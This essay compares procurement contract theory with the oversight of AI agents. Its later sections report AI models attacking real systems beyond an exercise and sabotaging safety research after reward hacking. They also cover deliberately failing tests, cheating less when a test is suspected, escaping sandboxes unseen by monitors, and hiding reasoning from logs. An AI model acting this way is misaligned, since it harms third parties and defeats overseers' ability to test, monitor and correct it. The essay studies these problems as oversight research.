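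An information rent is also the most that a contractor would pay to keep its secret. Suppose the buyer sends an inspector who discovers that the base cost is 10. The contractor would pay the inspector up to 0.5 to stay quiet under a single fixed price, but only up to 0.125 under the menu. Tirole and Laffont later concluded that a government that fears such collusion should use weaker incentives, because they leave less rent to protect.

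### Why complex work favours cost reimbursement

So far the buyer has known exactly what it wants to buy. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) starts from private construction projects, where the buyer pays for a detailed design and the two sides may have to renegotiate anything it leaves out.

Suppose a fixed price would make a builder find $5 million in savings that it would not look for under cost reimbursement, but each later change to the design causes a dispute that costs $500,000. A warehouse might need two changes, so the disputes would cost $1 million and the fixed price would be better. A hospital might need twenty, so the disputes would cost $10 million and the buyer would do better to reimburse costs and make changes as it went. A more detailed design would reduce the number of changes, but such a design costs more for a more complex project.

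Bajari and Tadelis concluded that buyers should prefer cost reimbursement for more complex projects. In an earlier version of their paper (1999), they also said that buyers of complex products can do better still by doing the work themselves. These conclusions are a reason to be wary of making fixed prices the default for government work, as current American rules do, though they allow exceptions.

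It also suggests that paying for an AI agent's computing regardless of the result is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who asks an agent to investigate an open research question will probably change the question several times, and would have to renegotiate a fixed price each time.

### Do real contracts follow the theory?

Some evidence fits the theory. In studies cited by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, American telephone companies charged less on average and reported higher profits when regulators capped their prices than when regulators based prices on their costs. But the Academy warns that efficient companies have more reason to want a price cap, so the difference may partly reflect which companies were under which scheme. A study of French public transport found that existing contracts were far from the best available. It concluded that a choice between a fixed price and cost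 reimbursement would have been significantly better for society.

Other evidence suggests that the theory concentrates on the smaller problem. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, analysed highway paving bids and estimated that the cost of adapting to changes made up about ten percent of the winning bid on average, or $2 million on a $20 million road. The distortions from private information and local market power were much smaller. Paving is fairly standard work. A contractor may have more to hide on a new weapon, but the weapon's design is also likely to change more.

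The most direct test comes from Britain, where regulators offered actual menus to the companies that run energy and water networks. Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2008) explains the one that the water regulator, Ofwat, proposed. Ofwat would set a baseline, its own estimate of what a company needed to spend. The company would then submit a forecast, and the forecast determined how much money it was allowed and what share of any saving it kept. The table shows the reward for a company that ends up spending 95, with all amounts as a percentage of the baseline:

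| Forecast | Share of savings the company keeps | Reward if it spends 95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 35% | 1.50 |
| 95 | 32.5% | 1.56 |
| 100 | 30% | 1.50 |
| 105 | 27.5% | 1.31 |
| 110 | 25% | 1.00 |

The company does best with an honest forecast of 95, but if the baseline is £100 million, exaggerating the forecast by £5 million costs it only £60,000. It would gain far more by persuading the regulator to raise the baseline. If the baseline were £105.6 million, an honest forecast of £95 million would be 90 percent of it, and by the same formula the company would earn about £3.4 million instead of £1.56 million. Ofwat proposed to base part of the baseline on companies' first business plans, and Oxera warned that this might lead companies to inflate them.

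The energy regulator Ofgem introduced the first British menu and later called its version the Information Quality Incentive. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework* (July 2018) left the menu's future open. Utility Week later reported that Ofgem planned to drop it because it had failed to stop companies submitting excessive cost forecasts and did not account for the quality of their plans. Ofgem intended to score the plans directly and reward or penalise companies based on the scores. The chapter on truth telling in Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) has a section on a Business Plan Incentive but none on the old menu.

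Laffont and Tirole assumed that the buyer already has a sound idea of the possible costs, so Ofgem's experience doesn't refute their theory. But a regulator that gets this idea largely from the companies is in a weaker position than the buyer in their model, and offering a menu of contracts can't correct that weakness.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Buyers leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee everything, and AI designers do the same when they specify what to reward. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this comparison in 2019. If someone pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase is in the way, the worker will walk around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom fill the gap. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell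 and Hadfield concluded that designers should build systems that can fill gaps the way people do, rather than hope to write a complete specification.

Today's AI models have learned much about human customs from human writing, and most would probably avoid breaking the vase. They can still fill a gap in their instructions badly, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it assumed somebody had authorised its attack on a real company. A human security tester would probably have stopped to ask.

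Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that the economics of hidden information applies directly to AI agents that pursue goals of their own. But they concede that a contract with an AI is poorly defined, and suggest treating a model's public release as the moment of signing. A model that hides its aims before release would then be a case of adverse selection, and one that withholds information afterwards a case of moral hazard. These terms give researchers a shared vocabulary, but the paper proves no results about which remedies would work.

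### Would more capable agents take more?

The economist Robin Hanson used the same theory to argue that one well-known fear about AI is exaggerated. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described this fear, a gradual loss of control, in two parts. First, AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as higher profits or fewer reported crimes, than the things they really want. Then systems that seek influence learn to do well on whatever test people set, spread through the economy, and eventually take control when people can no longer stop them.

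In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson took this to mean that as AI agents become more capable, they will extract so much extra rent that people end up worse off than without them. He found no support for that claim in the large literature on principals and agents. Economists usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and still find only modest rents and losses. Hanson thought it more plausible that people's gains and their agents' rents would grow roughly in proportion. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help running a kingdom, and thought it far from obvious that more capable advisers would leave the child worse off.

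Christiano has said that his scenario does not depend on unusually high rents. AI agents might earn only ordinary rents, but over time these would give them more influence than people have, and the damage would come from how they used that influence. Incentive theory can't settle whether this would happen, because it deals with how much an agent earns from a task, and the example above ends when the buyer pays.

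Hanson's point about perfectly rational agents is also weaker than it looks, because economists usually assume that the principal reasons perfectly too. Models in which the principal is less capable than the agent are rare, and a search that included conversations with several contract theorists turned up only two. The findings of modest rents therefore come mostly from models where principal and agent reason equally well, an equality that more capable AI would remove.

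Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The contractor in the example can choose only how hard to work. If it could also forge its cost records, and the buyer had never thought of forgery, the menu would fail. Economists could add forgery to the model, but the result would follow directly from the assumption, so some think little can be learned from such models. Defenders reply that the supply and demand model is just as simple but very useful, and that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. Both points are fair, but a supervisor still can't use a model to identify a dangerous action they have failed to think of.

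Hanson lists hidden information, difficulty of replacement, and ease of coordination among the factors that make agents harder to manage. He claimed only that smarter agents are no worse if everything else stays the same. With AI, several of these factors may change together. Developers can run many copies of one model, which makes each copy easy to replace but may also make it easier for the copies to coordinate.

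The size of their rents would depend on whether they compete or coordinate. In the example, an efficient contractor earns a rent of 0.125 because of what it knows, even though the buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. That rent would disappear if two efficient contractors bid against each other and drove the price down to 9.5, but not if they agreed to act like inefficient ones.

### Recent contract models for AI agents

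Researchers have begun to write contract models with AI agents in mind. The most concrete one is about a service that sells AI work. If the service charges for each token (a small chunk of text), it gains by making its AI write more than the task needs. It may also quietly use a cheaper AI model than its customer expects. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, studied what happens if the customer instead pays a share of the value of the results. The service secretly chooses an AI model and how many tokens to use. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens but levels off.

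Suppose the service has a cheap model that can reach at most 60 percent accuracy and an expensive one that can reach 90 percent. Running the cheap model is worthwhile for the service only if its share is above 1 percent, and for the expensive model the figure is 4 percent. If each percentage point of accuracy is worth $1 to the customer, Sreenivas and Larson's formulas give:

| Share paid to the service | Model it uses | Accuracy | Value the customer keeps |
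| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Cheap | 54.0% | $48.60 |
| 20% | Cheap | 57.0% | $45.60 |
| 25% | Cheap | 57.6% | $43.20 |
| 26% | Expensive | 76.2% | $56.35 |
| 40% | Expensive | 81.0% | $48.60 |

A customer who tried 10, 20 and 25 percent would conclude that paying more wasted money. At 26 percent the service switches models, and the customer is better off than at any lower share. Sreenivas and Larson proved that when the expensive model needs a larger share to be worth running, the service switches at most once as its share rises. They also derived the share that is best for the customer.

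They then fitted the curves to pairs of real AI models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simple learning algorithms, standing in for the customer and the service, settled on contracts close to the predicted one. The results depend on the assumptions that the customer can measure accuracy and knows the service's costs, and that the service seeks only profit. They are useful for buying from companies that sell AI work, but give little evidence about what an AI model itself would do.

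*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent with mistaken beliefs about the effects of its actions. In small simulations, the principal promised this agent higher payments than it promised a well-informed one but paid out less, because the agent overestimated how much it would earn. The principal benefited, but it knew exactly how the world worked, whereas someone supervising a more capable AI may be the one with mistaken beliefs.

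In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied when a principal should let an agent decide, without considering payment. They proved that a principal should hand over every possible decision only if it would agree with the agent's preferences after learning what the agent believes and wants. An agent whose aims differ from the principal's meets this condition only if the two are nearly perfectly aligned.

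Handing over a limited set of decisions requires much less. Suppose a forecaster always puts the chance of rain at 60 or 40 percent, and the principal is sure that it will rain after a 60 percent forecast and stay dry after a 40 percent one. Someone offers a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Whatever the price, the principal does at least as well by letting the forecaster decide whether to buy. They may still disagree, since after a 60 percent forecast the forecaster would refuse a 90-cent ticket that the principal would want.

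An agent with somewhat different aims can also be worth using if it is much better informed or can do things the principal can't. But an agent with more options may face different and riskier decisions, which the principal also has to judge. The proofs assume that both sides hold consistent beliefs and always choose what they expect to be best. Real AI systems often don't, and Herrmann and colleagues argue that this makes the problem harder.

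### What payment could mean to an AI

A company that sells AI work wants money, so a customer can offer it a menu of contracts. It is less obvious what a developer could offer the AI model itself. Some researchers think computing power could replace wages in the theory, since an agent with goals could use it to pursue them. That works only if the agent has such goals and can keep and use what it receives.

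The reward that developers give a model during training is a number that the training process uses to adjust the model, which can't save or spend it like a wage. Some alignment researchers therefore think of training as setting the motive itself. A contractor dislikes effort and has to be paid for it, whereas a developer tries to make a model that wants to do the work. If this succeeded completely, nobody would need a menu. A contractor that cared about the buyer's money as much as its own would say what its base cost was, and the buyer could pay the full-information average of 9.75.

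LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, similarly argues that people bring their own values to a job, but an AI agent has no inherent values because its developers program its objectives. Conflict arises when they specify those objectives badly. Rauba and colleagues point instead to experiments in which models pursued goals that nobody had deliberately given them, such as avoiding replacement. The two views are compatible if training can produce motives that the developer didn't choose. In Anthropic's experiments with reward hacking, for example, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research.

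A developer may therefore know what it rewarded without knowing what goals the model has. A menu could still help the developer learn what a model can do. If the menu offers easy problems worth 1 point each and hard ones worth 3, a strong model that solves 80 percent of the hard problems would average 2.4 points on each, so it should choose them. A weak model that solves only 20 percent would average 0.6, so it should choose the easy ones if it can solve more than 60 percent of them. The developer can then infer the models' abilities from their choices, provided that both are trying to score points.

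The ratchet effect limits this. A model that expects closer monitoring if it shows its ability has a reason to choose the easy problems, just as OpenAI's model had a reason to fail on purpose when a high score would have ruled out its deployment. The developer could promise not to act on the result, but that promise would be as hard to keep as the one behind confessions, because the developer ought to break it if the model turned out to be dangerous.

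Using a menu to reveal a model's aims would be harder still. Laffont and Tirole's contractors all want money and differ only in their costs, so the buyer can work out what each would choose. A developer that doesn't know what a model wants can't predict its choice, and a model hiding its aims can pick whatever a well-meaning one would.

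## Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

Contractors have money to lose, reputations to protect and roughly the same abilities as the officials who supervise them. An AI agent may have none of these. But its supervisor can do things that no official could do to a contractor, such as run it a thousand times on the same job.

### A gap in ability that may keep growing

A government that knows less than its contractor can hire someone who knows as much. The US Air Force's engine office understood the new methods for making engines last longer, and Gaylord Christle estimated the A-12's final cost more accurately than the companies building it. The government and its contractors recruit from the same pool of people, so when the government knows less, the cause is often its budgets and salaries.

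Once an AI agent is better at the work than any available expert, its supervisors can't close the gap by hiring one. The gap may also widen quickly. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, though Anthropic introduced the two models only ten weeks apart. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. If so, each generation of models helps people build the next one sooner, while people's own abilities stay about the same.

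This weakens the most basic countermeasure, keeping staff who can judge the work, but hasn't yet eliminated it. METR was unsure but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. The clearest progress has also been on tasks whose results can be checked, where human supervisors need the least expertise.

### How oversight fares as the gap widens

Economists have few models of a principal who is less capable than the agent, but AI researchers have begun to measure the problem directly. Besides debate and planted code flaws, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested two other games in which a guard tried to stop another model from getting its way. Their estimates for all four, at a gap of 400 Elo points, were:

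| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with other players which of them is secretly a killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time.

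Extra ability didn't always help the stronger side. More capable judges were better at judging debates, and making the debaters more capable didn't make judging harder. In the code game, ability helped the attackers more than the guards because more capable attackers were more likely to produce a flaw that worked at all, not because they hid their flaws better. The games are also much simpler than real supervision. The models misbehaved only because the researchers told them to, and people could often have spotted the planted flaws easily.

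These estimates assume that the guard can get help through nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises one that is stronger again. Whether this helps depends on how far the task favours the supervisor. Suppose a supervisor is 800 points weaker than the AI it has to oversee. The formulas that Engels and colleagues use give these chances of success:

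| | One step of 800 points | Four steps of 200 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catching and cheating are equally hard | 1% | 0.3% |
| The task gives the supervisor an 800-point head start | 50% | 88% |

Splitting the gap into steps helps only if each step is very likely to succeed, because all of them have to. The supervisor has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at each of the four steps with the head start, and a 24 percent chance without it. The Lean proof checker gives its users an enormous head start in mathematics, but nobody has found anything similar for most alignment research.

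Engels and colleagues also point out that the risk builds up if oversight has to be repeated. If it has a 90 percent chance of working on each new generation of models, it has a 48 percent chance of working on seven generations in a row.

More recent experiments suggest that factors other than the size of the gap also matter. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half started with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help.

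In most settings, weaker AI models did not improve nearly as much as people did when they acted as judges, although some were closer to the debaters in ability. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models had less room to improve than the people did. A judge who chooses correctly between two answers 58 percent of the time is still a poor supervisor.

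The best oversight method may also depend on how weak the supervisor is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models settled their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. This improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 percent on average compared with ordinary debate, but made stronger judges' results slightly worse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that it is too early to rank such methods for agents in real use.

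### Nothing to fine or imprison

A false certificate under the Truth in Negotiations Act can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, and a person who commits fraud can go to prison. An AI agent has no assets or liberty to lose. It also lacks legal personality, the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and be sued. According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), the leading article on whether an AI could have this status is more than thirty years old. For now, a court that wants to punish an agent's conduct has to look for a person or company behind the agent.

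Every countermeasure that makes a contractor pay for being wrong, including certified cost data, engine warranties, fixed prices and triple damages for fraud, is weaker against an AI agent. A developer can retrain a model or withdraw it from use, which resembles banning a contractor from future work. But that threat can deter only a model that acts to avoid being retrained or withdrawn, and such a model also has a reason to hide its mistakes.

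Britain's Department for Transport dealt with a mild version of this problem by requiring loans from the train companies' parent firms. An AI developer could likewise accept responsibility for what its agents do.

### Copies that fail together

Suppose each of a contractor's 100 engineers has a 1 percent chance of reporting a fraud. If they decide independently, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will report it. If the engineers were instead 100 copies of an AI model that all make the same choice in the same situation, the chance would still be 1 percent, and the copies could keep the fraud secret without communicating.

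Real copies don't always behave identically, because their instructions differ and chance affects what they write. But the example shows why rewards for insiders may achieve less among copies than among people. The same problem affects independent checks and rival suppliers, because even models from different companies share many errors.

Adding more AI judges doesn't necessarily help. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent by weighting and combining people's votes, but no method of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even on larger panels. On panels of similar judges, minority judges who were right switched answers more often than minority judges who were wrong. This pattern reversed when the judges were more varied. A supervisor who wants a second opinion should therefore look for a different kind of judge before adding more of the same kind.

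### Work that arrives faster than people can review it

The Pentagon's award-fee boards could take six months to judge a contractor's work. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that its new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A computer can check a formal proof, but people would struggle to review open-ended research if agents produced it that fast.

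*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) derives how much of an agent's work people have to review. Suppose an agent gets 55 percent of its tasks right, a reviewer catches 65 percent of the errors in the work they read, and the client needs 80 percent of the final results to be right. Reviewing everything would correct about 29 percent of the tasks, and reaching 80 percent requires correcting 25 percent. The reviewer therefore has to read about 85 percent of the agent's work, so delegation saves little of the time it was supposed to save.

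Review can also hide a decline in the agent's performance. If an agent gets 67 percent of its tasks right and a reviewer fixes 70 percent of the errors, the client sees a success rate of 90 percent. If the agent then drops to 50 percent, the client still sees 85 percent. A supervisor should therefore record how good the work was before anyone corrected it. These results come from a mathematical model with fixed error rates, and real reviewers would probably catch fewer errors as they got tired.

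An auditor with too much to read can check a random sample, which is enough to estimate an error rate but won't stop a disastrous action outside the sample. An agent's speed therefore weakens award-fee boards and independent review most where one mistake can do serious harm. An AI checker can keep up with the agent, but it helps only if it doesn't share the agent's flaws.

### Models that recognise tests

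AI models often consider whether their whole task is a simulation. Companies rarely have this doubt about a contract, though they may behave better while an inspector is on site. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

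A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently, so Anthropic looked for signs in the model's internal activity that the suspicion had shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how these choices changed, or by how much. Without that estimate, it's hard to know how far to discount Mythos 5.2's good results.

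A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards) fell from 34 to 7 percent. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used only one task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

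Suppose a model cheats 7 percent of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 34 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects this in 90 percent of tests and 10 percent of real tasks, testers will measure a cheating rate of about 10 percent, while the rate on real tasks will be about 31 percent.

Recent improvements are hard to interpret because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's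 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI have disagreed about whether newer models behaved better in another set of tests because of their training or because they recognised the tests.

Test awareness weakens any method that relies on an agent's record, including reference-class forecasting and choosing a model by its test results. Good behaviour is weak evidence if the model knew someone was watching, but bad behaviour still counts against it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model writes that its victims are simulated. A supervisor can also check samples of ordinary work, where there is no staged test to recognise.

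### Running the same agent again and again

Testers can run an AI agent through the same task many times and count how often something goes wrong, which the government could not do with the development of the A-12. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 43 times with Mythos 5. In nine of the runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a test of one run would have had a 79 percent chance of missing this behaviour, and a test of ten runs would have had a 10 percent chance.

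AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. Reruns like these make it much easier to tell an honest error from a lie.

Repeating tests is less useful for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, 1,000 test runs have a 99 percent chance of missing it. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a month, it would happen about 100 times a month. Testers can also overlook misconduct, and AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimum figures because its monitor may miss some cases.

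### Complete records and a view inside

Logs of an agent's commands can give a supervisor far better records than contract auditors get, which strengthens audits more than any disclosure law could. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other case as serious.

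But a complete record helps only if someone searches it well. Anthropic's original scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set that contained the fourth incident. The larger search relied on Claude to find misconduct by other Claude models, so it was only weakly independent.

Models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so logs don't capture it. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of AISI's December findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

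AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64 percent of runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

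Researchers can also look inside the model. An official can't examine a planner's brain to find out whether a cost estimate was sincere, but Anthropic's tools found signs of test awareness in Claude's internal activity. Such tools could help a supervisor detect hidden characteristics before relying on an agent. But they sometimes produce false explanations, and they require access to the model's internals, which customers of the leading companies don't have. Kolt says it is still scientifically open what an AI agent "knows", which makes it hard to apply the legal rule that agents must tell their principals any important facts they know.

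### Motives that training can shape

A government has to accept that its contractors want profit, but an AI agent doesn't have to want it. If the developer could reliably train the agent to care about doing the job honestly, most of the countermeasures used in contracting would be unnecessary.

Anthropic's research suggests that how a model is trained matters a great deal. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is very different from resisting temptation. The models also improved when trained on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved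 scores on that test but not results on separate audits.

Staff at the job-training centres could similarly improve the measured result without helping anyone. Teaching an AI the reasons for good behaviour seems to generalize better than having it practise for the test. But success on one test of fictional dilemmas doesn't show that the training works everywhere. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

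Training can also give a model motives that nobody intended, as it did in Anthropic's experiments with reward hacking. Shaping a model's motives therefore makes supervision easier only to the extent that developers can check whether the training worked.

### The developer in the middle

The simple comparison treats the AI agent as the contractor and leaves out the company that developed it. In many ways, that company is more like a contractor than the agent is. It seeks profit, owns assets and signs contracts. Customers can sue it, auditors can examine it and legislatures can regulate it.

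Delegation therefore happens twice. The public and the developer's customers rely on the developer to supply a safe product, and the developer relies on the model to behave as intended. Fines, certified disclosure, outside audits and rewards for human whistleblowers can influence the developer much as they influence Raytheon or Oracle. They can't influence the model directly, but they can give the developer a reason to test, monitor and train it better.

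The developer also has an interest in finding that its model is safe. METR tested Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's case that its models are safe. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they worked only from the company's own report and called their review "relatively lightweight". GAO would not consider such an arrangement managerially independent.

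Developers sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. These disclosures are valuable, but a public that relies on them is trusting developers to report the defects in their own products.

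monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose putting independent evaluators inside the developer. The evaluators would test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of AI agents and that they would detect a rogue one. A first pilot is under way with OpenAI. This would give evaluators far better access than Maximus had to Oracle's work in Oregon, though someone would still have to act on what they found. AISI is developing standards too, but in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it states that it does not seek to make them mandatory.

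Financial penalties also deter too little when the damage could exceed what a developer owns. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It would have a financial reason to spend up to $100 million on prevention, when a hundred times as much might be justified. Requiring insurance or a guarantee from a richer company would narrow this gap. Nobody could cover the largest losses, though, so rules that apply before an accident matter more for those.

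The threat of a lawsuit may also give an AI developer a strong incentive to find hidden flaws in its model's goals without giving it a reliable way to look for them. An engine maker facing an expensive warranty claim, by contrast, can take the engine apart and find the worn component.

### Do the differences defeat the comparison?

One view is that the comparison fails if AI agents can't be checked by experts of equal ability or punished for lying. Contract oversight, when it works, relies on officials being able to hire such experts and courts being able to punish a dishonest contractor. Without either, the remaining methods may achieve nothing. An AI agent could sign a false certificate without fearing a penalty, or pass an inspection it has recognised as a test. On this view, the comparison is also dangerous, because familiar procedures could reassure people who can no longer tell whether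 those procedures work. The "green" rating for Britain's rail competition reassured senior managers in this way, even though they were dealing with an ordinary spreadsheet model.

The other view is that the differences change which lessons transfer. Kolt argues that economic theory and the law of agency still identify the right problems, including hidden information and unclear authority. But incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not solve those problems for AI agents, so Kolt wants new technical and legal systems that make agents' activities visible and hold someone liable for the harm agents cause. A supervisor could rely less on penalties for the agent and more on repeated testing, full records and rules for developers.

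For current agents, the second view has more support. Testers caught Mythos 5's misconduct, reran it and learned something about its causes without punishing the model or matching its skill at hacking. But they could recognise the misconduct because breaking into a real company's systems is plainly wrong. Supervisors have much less evidence to judge by when an agent produces a subtly mistaken research result that no human expert can evaluate. Procurement offers no precedent for this, because even the most ignorant buyer could, in principle, have found someone who understood the work.
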